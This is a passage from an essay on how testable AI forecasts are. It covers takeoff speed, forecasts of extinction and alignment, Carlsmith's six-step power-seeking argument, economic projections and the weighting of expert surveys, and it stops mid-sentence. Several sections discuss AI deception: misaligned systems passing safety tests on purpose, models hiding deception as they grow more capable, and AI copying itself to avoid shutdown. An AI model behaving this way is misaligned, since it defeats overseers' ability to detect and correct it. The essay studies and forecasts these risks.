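Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower takeoff. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion he had with Kokotajlo on November 27, three weeks after METR published its assessment. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

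Erdil attributes the difference mainly to the idea of a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI improves its own algorithms without much more computing power or outside data, and each improvement helps it find the next. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

A simplified calculation shows why the two forecasts can differ so much. Suppose AI does all the research with a fixed supply of computing power, and research speed doubles each time the AI's capability doubles. Suppose also that each doubling of capability takes *k* times as much research as the last, because ideas get harder to find. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the one before.

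| *k* | First doubling | Second doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 6 months | 4.8 months | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2.4 | 6 months | 7.2 months | 13 years |

An explosion and a gradual slowdown differ at first by only a couple of months. METR's plausible range for Anthropic's acceleration, from 1.3 to 3, is much too wide to detect a difference that small, so two people could accept METR's estimate and still disagree about which will follow.

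Part of the dispute is about facts a company could check. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing power for experiments was probably a major cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause, but researchers also use computing power for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, AI contributed less to the acceleration and a feedback loop is further away. Records of how Anthropic divided its computing power could help settle this.

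Tadepalli also argues that METR's assessment has no bearing on whether automated AI research would lead to AI that beats experts in every other field. Progress in those fields may depend on collecting data from the outside world, which takes time however good the researchers are. This dispute is mostly theoretical, and Anthropic's records from 2026 can't settle it because AI had not yet taken over AI research.

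The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the discussion, had recently moved closer to Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, based on its success in fields where answers are easy to check. The argument depends on how much AI research resembles those fields. Models can often check an experiment against a score, but the evidence suggests that success on benchmarks only partly carries over to real work.

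Unequal access doesn't obviously explain the disagreement, since Erdil works at a leading AI company and Kokotajlo doesn't. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. For the same year, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions should be checkable by the end of 2027, but Erdil's could come true whether or not AI can speed up its own development for long.

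## Forecasting how hard alignment is and how likely catastrophe is

Unlike Kokotajlo and Erdil, people who forecast how hard alignment is may never find out whether they were right, and those who forecast human extinction can only learn that it hasn't happened yet.

### Why success is hard to recognise

The question of how hard alignment is concerns AI far more capable than people, and nobody has yet built AI that surpasses people in every field that matters. Developers can test alignment methods on today's models, but a method that works on a weaker model may fail on a stronger one. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe the wider problem of forecasting existential catastrophe (extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

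Developers might not know whether a highly capable system is aligned even after they have built it. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a system with the wrong goals may be better able to pursue them once it is deployed. It would then have a reason to behave well in tests, including tests for deception. Suppose an aligned system passes a test 99% of the time and a deceptive one passes 98% of the time. If an observer thought the two were equally likely before the test, a pass would make them only 50.3% sure that the system was aligned.

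Carlsmith expects weaker systems to attempt cruder deceptions, which may give developers early warnings. But a parent who easily catches a child lying can't conclude that they would catch a much cleverer adult. Developers who had removed deception from weaker models could likewise wrongly assume that they would catch it in stronger ones.

Forecasts of extinction have a simpler problem. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them, and if it doesn't, survival is little evidence for one low probability over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* considers a case in which one group puts the chance of extinction by AI at 3%, another puts it at 0.4%, and people survive to 2100. The first group gave survival a 97% chance and the second 99.6%, so an observer who initially thought the groups equally likely to be right would now give the second a 50.7% chance of being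 right.

### The tournament's extinction forecasts

The 3% and 0.4% are real forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its organisers asked for the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report how widely the answers varied within each group.

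| AI extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | near zero | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Different timelines explain only part of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

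The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of the tournament's experts across all subjects had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But concern about extinction extends well beyond that movement. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

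Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave high probabilities of catastrophe from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from differences in how dangerous people think the world is in general. The way organisers ask the question can matter even more. When they asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, and gave different examples, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the tournament didn't test this.

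Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants argued for four months and were rewarded for persuasive explanations, but neither side materially changed the other's views. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, and did so more freely when there was little risk of embarrassing feedback. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

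Another possible explanation for that pattern is that some forecasters think AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable than people, so they make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The format may also have contributed to the lack of agreement. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement remembered slow exchanges in written threads, and one thought replies often took more than a week.

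If one side had a better record on questions that had resolved, outsiders would have some reason to trust its forecasts of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions resolved by mid-2025 with their forecasts of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Forecasting skill could still be weakly linked to views on extinction. A score based on 38 questions depends a lot on luck, which pushes any measured correlation towards zero. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5 with participants' true skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and views on extinction would show up as only 0.2. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts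 9%. The answer will help show who understood the pace of AI progress, but being right about when AGI arrives doesn't guarantee being right about whether it kills anyone.

As a substitute for feedback on questions about the distant future, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of extinction from every cause. The method could identify better forecasters if effort brings people closer to the truth and the truth is the easiest thing for them to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds for AI extinction, because there is so little evidence to study. They add that future participants could copy the medians from the first tournament.

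### Sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the work in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The study brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in effective altruism suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table shows the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

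| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

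The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap doesn't measure opinion in general. They wanted to know why it persisted. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason. The groups agreed on whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about how soon it would far exceed people in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

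The participants searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the organisers expected even one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the difficulty. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance, but would raise this to 10% if METR made such a finding. The sceptic must then think the finding has at most a 1% chance, because 1% of 10% is 0.1%. Somebody with a very low estimate can't expect to see evidence that would raise it greatly. The finding could still change the sceptic's mind a lot if it came, but beforehand it looks like a poor way to settle the argument, because the sceptic thinks it unlikely.

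The institute traced much of the remaining disagreement to assumptions that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. Both reasonably summarise some part of history, but no record of past cases shows which applies to AI.

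The concerned were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the study suggested that this is because anyone predicting a break with precedent has to give a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the precedent. Researchers can test whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse in other subjects, and the institute lists this as a topic for future work.

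### Carlsmith's six steps

A long argument is easier to examine if its author attaches a probability to each step. Carlsmith did this for the risk that AI will seek power against its developers' intentions. The argument concerns AI agents that make plans, understand their situation, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or persuasion. Each probability is conditional on the previous steps, and all six steps must happen by 2070. The last column shows each probability raised by ten percentage points, up to a limit of 100%.

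| Step | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Building such agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Agents that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 50% |
| Some agents in use seek power and cause damage on the scale of $1 trillion | 65% | 75% |
| This permanently disempowers all of humanity | 40% | 50% |
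| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 13% |

If two people differed by a seemingly small ten points on every step, one would end up with a risk estimate more than twice the other's. Subtracting ten points from each of Carlsmith's figures gives 1.6%, while Carlsmith's own high-end values gave about 40%.

No step has resolved under an agreed rule. The first step is the closest to resolving and now looks much more likely than 65%, because AI has already solved mathematical problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. If we set it to 100% and leave the others unchanged, the total rises from 5% to 8%, but this would be an update about timelines. The third step is about alignment difficulty, and nobody can check its 40% by watching AI get better at mathematics.

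Splitting the argument into steps shows where people disagree, though it doesn't make their forecasts any easier to score. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes how Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters for their own probability for each step and published them individually. A reader can see whether a low overall probability comes from doubting that AI will seek power or from expecting people to stop it in time.

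The choice of steps can also bias the final estimate. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith asks what must go wrong to produce a catastrophe instead of what must go right to reach lasting safety. People tend to avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so multiplying many steps makes the final outcome look unlikely. If safety requires four things and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance, the estimated chance of safety is 41% and the risk is 59%.

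Uncertainty about each step's probability also matters. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, accounted for it and reached a best estimate of 1.6%, arguing that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. A smaller example shows how the average risk can be much higher than the typical risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. If the three are unrelated, the average risk is 12.5%, but in seven cases out of eight the risk is about 8% or less.

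An average is still the right figure for estimating the chance of a single catastrophe. The steps may well be related, because if alignment is hard, several of them become more likely at once. If all three probabilities are equally likely to be 90% or 10%, and always match, the average risk rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. Nobody has the data to say how closely Carlsmith's steps are related.

### Whether policymakers should use the numbers

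Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on such probabilities. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use records of past accidents, but there is no comparable record for extinction by AI. An astronomer can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the risk from large ones, but no tested theory does this for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varied widely in the 2022 tournament, where the experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate.

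They also argue that a good track record can't justify these judgements. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. They conclude that a habit of exaggerating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

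This goes too far, because their calculation gives the two forecasters different questions, so chance differences between the questions outweigh the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough to tell them apart. Roughly 800 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. About four of those events would happen, and the second forecaster would have predicted eight. A tournament could therefore detect exaggeration about rare events in general. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds on one point, which is that a tournament couldn't show that someone who judges rare floods and coups well also judges AI well.

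Their political argument is that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would help across a range of risk levels, even if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader thought policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

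*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024) defends the use of probabilities. Hickman worked at the forecasting website Metaculus and had helped write up the 2022 tournament, and so had a stake in the dispute. Hickman argues, among other things, that numbers make people accountable because others can check who predicts AI progress well. That works for AI progress but, so far, not for extinction.

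A stronger reply is that governments can't avoid the question. A government that spends nothing on preventing a catastrophe is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost. A rough estimate can settle some decisions even when nobody can say which of two estimates is right. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. A precaution that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both above that threshold. A precaution that costs $1 trillion and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%, so the experts' estimate would justify it and the superforecasters' would not.

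Recent policy work has moved towards this use of forecasts. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to help build scenarios. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They also note that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular policy would change that chance.

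Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking for more than a probability. Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You might give a star a one-in-three chance, but you have direct evidence for only one side in six, and as many as four sides could have stars. Lohn would have experts state how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against, and leave the rest as ignorance:

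probability = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against)

An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% might assign 0.25 to the evidence for it and 0.75 to the evidence against, leaving nothing unknown. Another might assign 0.001 and 0.003, and consider the remaining 0.996 unknown. The second expert's probability is fragile, because raising the evidence for catastrophe to 0.002 would lift it to 40%. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned in the paired study could agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it, but nobody asked them whether they do. Lohn acknowledges that the new figures are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and experts have had less practice at giving them.

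People can also judge an argument without knowing its author's record. They can find a contradiction, a missing step or a false claim about how AI models work, and a forecast that depends on one deserves less weight. This works well for rejecting bad arguments but much less well for choosing between the rest, as the participants in the paired study found after eight weeks of looking for each other's mistakes.

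### Narrower questions that give feedback

Forecasters can learn about alignment by asking about models that exist or soon will. For example, they can ask whether a particular training method will halve how often a particular model lies on a fixed test. Anthropic's AI agents have already produced many results of this kind.

Another question is whether a predicted misbehaviour will appear in the next generation of models. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a set of claims, some of which could be forecast this way. One is that AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A forecaster could predict how often a given company's next model will distinguish tests from real requests, and check the prediction soon after the model's release. Lohn mentions an experiment in which models kept up a deception 85% of the time, and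 a forecaster could predict that figure for their successors.

Running 20 such tests on each of four new models a year would give a forecaster 80 results. Results from the same model are not independent, but this is still far more feedback than anyone gets on catastrophe. People with opposing views of alignment could write down their predictions before the tests. Someone who expects deception to grow with capability should then lose credibility if it keeps shrinking as models become more capable.

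If Carlsmith's argument about deception is right, then as models get better at foreseeing the consequences of their actions, they should do less that leads developers to correct them. A falling rate of observed deception could therefore mean that developers have reduced deception or that models have become better at hiding it. To investigate, developers can train a model to conceal a goal and ask testers who don't know the goal to find it. Forecasters can predict whether the testers will succeed, and they can check their predictions for any model that people know how to train this way, but not for one clever enough to deceive both the testers and the people who trained it.

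## A classification of common AI forecasting questions

Alignment and other topics mix questions people can learn to forecast with questions they can't, so it helps to sort the common questions one at a time.

The table rates twelve common questions. A question is "testable" if forecasters can build skill on it and others can check that skill. It is "partly testable" if some of its parts permit skill but the whole does not, and "untestable so far" if nobody can yet show skill on it. The ratings are rough judgements, and the counts are for a year like 2026.

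| Question | Clear resolution rule | Similar questions resolved per year | Delay | Stability | Parts that resolve | Simple rule beaten? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's benchmark score | Yes | Dozens | Up to a year | Fair, until saturation | Yes | Some signs | Testable |
| Time horizon | Yes, while the tasks last | Several | Months | Fair | Yes | No | Testable |
| Chip spending or AI revenue | Yes | A dozen or more | Months | Fair | Yes | No | Testable |
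| Price of a given capability | Yes | Dozens | Months | Fair | Yes | Unknown | Testable |
| Solution of a named open problem | Yes | Up to hundreds | Unpredictable | Poor | Few | No | Testable over many problems |
| Success of a named alignment method | Yes, on a fixed test | Dozens or more | Days to months | Fair, on similar models | Yes | By a trained AI, on research ideas in general | Testable |
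| Effect on growth and jobs | For the totals, not for AI's share | 4 growth figures, 12 jobs reports | Years | Good so far | Yes | No | Partly testable |
| Arrival of human-level AI | Depends on the definition | None | Unknown | Poor | Some | Too early to tell | Partly testable |
| Full automation of AI research | Needs a judge | None | Unknown | Poor | Some | Too early to tell | Partly testable |
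| Takeoff speed | Only for the current pace | One or two | Unknown | Poor | Some | Too early to tell | Partly testable |
| Alignment difficulty overall | No | None | Perhaps forever | Unknown | Few | No outcome to score | Untestable so far |
| Extinction | Yes, but with no survivors to apply it | None | Decades | Unknown | Few | No outcome to score | Untestable so far |

### Reasons for the ratings

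Benchmark scores provide the best feedback. The AI Digest group predicted several of them closely in 2025, and a forecaster who predicted dozens a year could build a useful record fairly quickly. Time horizons also give regular feedback, but extrapolating the faster trend has worked better than the expert panel's judgement.

Publicly traded chipmakers and cloud companies publish accounts every quarter, so forecasts of their spending and revenue can soon be checked against reported figures. Checking a price forecast requires only a fixed test and the developers' price lists. Forecasters have paid less attention to prices than to test scores, so it's unclear whether anyone can forecast prices more accurately than by extrapolating the trend.

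A forecast about one Millennium Prize problem is weak evidence of anyone's skill. But AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October 2026, as Todd notes, so a forecaster could now give probabilities for a hundred named problems and have a meaningful score within a year or two. The stability rating is low because this became possible so suddenly. As late as that summer, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem during the year.

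A question about a named alignment method is testable if it specifies a model and a test. Anthropic's agents showed that feedback can be fast, and the success of the AI model trained to compare research ideas suggests that forecasting skill is possible on such questions.

Forecasters can check parts of the questions about human-level AI and the full automation of AI research, such as how well AI performs particular tasks. But neither event has happened, and the dates that survey respondents gave for human-level AI shifted by decades depending on how the question was worded. Takeoff is in the same group because outsiders can now estimate how fast one company is improving its models, but not whether each improvement will keep speeding up the next.

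Alignment difficulty has no agreed outcome. Extinction has a clear one, but survival barely favours one low forecast over another.

### Rewriting a question about human-level AI

Forecasters have answered several versions of the question "When will AI reach human level?", and a date for one version does not apply to the others. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, points out that human-level machine intelligence requires AI to outperform people at all tasks, while "transformative AI" could merely complement them at some. Metaculus has both a weak and a strong definition of AGI, and the tournament's definition of advanced AI falls between them.

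*2025 in AI predictions* argues that "AGI" is becoming a less useful term, so it is more important to state what would count as AGI. It includes a 2023 prediction by Jessica Taylor about a word puzzle that asks for 20 words with particular repetitions. Taylor thought AI might solve that exact puzzle by 2025 but would probably fail at a similar task that people find easy. She later marked the prediction false. The prediction was specific enough to be judged, but solving a word puzzle is a tiny part of what people mean by human-level AI.

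The official could replace the vague question with six narrower ones, all of which resolve at the end of 2027.

| Aspect of human-level AI | Question |
|---|---|
| Long tasks | Will METR report a public model with a 50% time horizon of at least 200 hours? |
| Messy work | Will a public model do at least half of 100 tasks, drawn at random from a named company's work, to the standard its managers expect of staff? |
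| Cost | Will it do those tasks for less than the company pays people to do them? |
| Physical work | Will a robot wash the dishes as fast as a person in nine out of ten homes it has never entered? |
| New ideas | Will AI solve at least ten of 50 open problems that a panel of mathematicians lists in advance? |
| Adoption | Will a named survey find that workers use generative AI in at least 10% of their working hours? |

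A good threshold separates forecasters who disagree. If the time horizon starts at 27 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 350 hours by the end of 2027. If it returns to doubling every seven months, it will reach only about 100 hours. A threshold of 200 hours therefore separates forecasters who trust the faster trend from those who trust the slower one, while almost everyone in both groups would predict that the time horizon will exceed 50 hours.

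The six rewritten questions cover far less than the original's "every task", so all six answers could be yes while AI remained unable to run a school or negotiate a treaty. Developers might also train their models and robots for these particular tests, which would make success weaker evidence of general ability.

The largest loss is the link between the parts and the whole. Suppose two people each give a 50% chance that all six answers will be yes, and neither expects human-level AI by 2030 otherwise. If the answers are all yes, one would put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 90% and the other at 10%. Their overall forecasts are

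0.5 × 0.9 = 45% and 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%

If they also agree on each of the six questions, they'll get identical scores, so we can't use the scores to tell who is right on the question the official asked. People do disagree in this way. Epoch AI notes that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI can expect it to take longer without expecting slower progress on benchmarks. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland's forecasts and Ege Erdil's.

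The official could ask both people to write down the 90% and the 10% in advance. This would stop either person from deciding afterwards that the six results never mattered, though it would not show which figure is right.

Even a precise question can become impossible to score. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey gave a median 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion during 2025. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework that contained the ratings, so nobody could score the forecasts. The time horizon question has a similar weakness, because METR may not have tasks long enough to distinguish a horizon of 200 hours from one of 350. That question therefore needs a fallback rule, such as letting a named panel decide.

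### Economic growth and jobs

Economic forecasts have an advantage over forecasts of human-level AI because government statisticians already measure the outcome. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, and participants took about eight hours on average to complete the survey.

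The participants forecast the US economy first with no assumption about the pace of AI progress, and then assuming it would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows median forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP). Its "AI experts" group combines AI company staff and policy researchers.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
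|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet they expected economic growth to stay close to its recent rate. Their most common reason was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did. They expected the share of adults who have or are seeking a job to fall from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 61.0% by 2030. In the rapid scenario, they expected it to fall to 59.3% by 2030 and 55.0% by 2050.

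The feedback on these forecasts will be clear. Statisticians publish growth every quarter, and although they revise their figures, nobody has to argue about whether growth has "arrived". But the feedback will also be slow, and a single result will contain little information. Annual growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, so a rule of "no change" makes almost the same forecast as the economists. Growth of 2.5% would hardly show that they have more skill than the rule.

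The economists differed more from other professional forecasters. Of nine forecasts from government agencies, banks and similar bodies for 2025–2029, eight predicted growth of between 1.9% and 2.1%. The economists' typical range, which they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, ran from 1.0% to 4.0%. For a normal distribution, this implies a standard deviation of about 1.17 percentage points. Using the same limits on error as for the coin-tosser, the number of five-year periods needed to tell a forecast of 2.5% from one of 2.0% is about

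*n* = [(1.645 + 0.842) × 1.17 / (2.5 − 2.0)]² ≈ 34

That would take 170 years. Forecasters could collect results faster by making predictions for many countries, but a worldwide recession would affect most of them at once.

Growth figures also don't measure how much AI contributed, and nobody can rerun the US economy without AI to find out. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasts of cause and effect using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. It uses a game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the results.

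Karger and colleagues used their three scenarios to better isolate the effect of AI. Participants predicted which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match for AI in 2030. Forecasts for the scenario the panel chooses can be compared with official figures, but forecasts for the other two can never be scored. Economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance, so their forecasts for it will probably go unscored. Even if it happens, a world with rapid progress may differ from one without it in other ways, so the forecasts may still not isolate AI's effect.

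The study also estimated how much each source of disagreement and uncertainty contributed to the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3%, and disagreement about growth within a scenario for 16.1%. Almost all of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Some economists may have imagined more capable AI than others when they read the same scenario, which would exaggerate the disagreement about economics, but the researchers think this effect was limited.

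If they are right, better forecasts of AI capability would do little to settle the economists' disagreement. Capability forecasts can be checked within months, but the economic consequences may take decades to become clear. This is the main reason to rate questions about growth and jobs as only partly testable.

Some intermediate steps resolve sooner. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 10.1% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3.4% in 2024, and surveys can measure this share every year. Todd reports that, on a similar question for the end of 2025, most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected about 4%, while the actual figure was 5.7%. Someone could become good at forecasting adoption without knowing how much it will add to GDP.

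### Favourable conditions without skill

People can develop skill at forecasting testable questions, but they may not do so. AI revenue is clearly defined and frequently reported, yet the AI Digest group's forecast for 2025 was about half the actual $30.4 billion.

Epoch AI looked for the cause and found that the survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters seem to have expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Todd may have made the opposite error in forecasting $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, though that result isn't in yet.

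Someone who gives extinction a 3% chance may have excellent reasons and may even be right. Calling the question untestable so far means only that nobody can demonstrate this with a record of forecasts, so some estimates may still be more reasonable than others.

### Questions that change group

Until recently, takeoff speed would have been classed as untestable, because nobody outside the AI companies had measured how fast any of them was accelerating. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic provided the first substantial outside estimate.

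Forecasts of how much AI development will speed up are still hard to score. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, although METR had used a longer baseline period and its estimate was very uncertain. Someone who had predicted a 1.5-fold speedup could not tell from the headline whether they had been wrong.

Anthropic has a written threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, but people can apply it differently. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read the same rule alongside METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. A forecaster would have needed to know whose interpretation would count.

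People may also disagree about one part of takeoff even after measuring the part before it. Companies can count how much code their staff produce, but they have to infer how much this speeds up research. Thomas Kwa discusses an argument that shows why this is difficult. Suppose engineers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and each unit of code needs a fixed amount of the other work. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, a 100-hour project takes 55 hours (5 of coding and 50 of other work), so engineers produce about 1.8 times as much. Even instant coding would only double their output. But if they can use extra code to test more ideas without doing more of the other work, output can rise much further, though many of those ideas may be worthless. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

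A question can also become less testable, as the time horizon will if METR can't build tasks long enough to challenge new models.

### Expertise as a matter of degree

Expertise and the conditions that produce it are matters of degree, so three groups may seem too crude. The amount of skill that a record can reveal also varies continuously. For yes-or-no questions with equally likely outcomes, and with the same limits on error as before, a decade of two resolved questions a year is enough to identify somebody who is right about 80% of the time. With ten questions a year, a decade is enough to identify somebody who is right 63% of the time, and with a hundred a year, somebody who is right 54% of the time.

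The boundaries between the groups are therefore partly for convenience. A forecaster with outstanding skill might prove it on a question that would never reveal a slight advantage. But the difference between a few results and none is one of kind, because a record with no resolved questions can't show any level of skill.

Forecasters can also be much better at some parts of a question than others. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares the technical and political predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents and was about right on the computing power of the largest training run in 2024. He was wrong to expect a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026; several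 still compete independently.

These are a few predictions from one forecaster and his colleagues, and some are hard to score, but they fit the pattern of fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein found in other professions. Nardo adds that politics will increasingly shape how AI develops, and nobody can forecast a treaty or a public backlash by extrapolating a trend. Someone who predicts the date of human-level AI may therefore combine proven skill at forecasting computing power with untested guesses about whether governments will let companies use it.

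## How much weight to give expert surveys

Anyone who reports a survey of AI experts has to decide how much each answer counts. The simplest choice, and the one behind most headline figures, is to count everyone equally. An analyst can instead give more weight to people with better credentials or better forecasting records.

Most surveys already use credentials crudely, because they invite only conference authors and so give everyone else a weight of zero. Finer weights based on credentials have a poor record in other fields. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them can produce badly calibrated forecasts. Peer ratings don't help much either. In six panels, they matched experts' experience and publications but not their performance.

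### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method of weighting experts by their track record is the "classical model", which the risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Analysts have since used it on subjects including volcanoes, nuclear safety and food poisoning.

The analyst begins with seed questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. General knowledge questions are unsuitable because experts answer them no better than other people, and the results don't predict how well experts will perform in their field. For each seed question, an expert gives a median, a low figure they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

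These three figures create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *M* is the number of seed questions, *s* the share of true answers that fell in an interval and *p* the share that should have, the expert's error is

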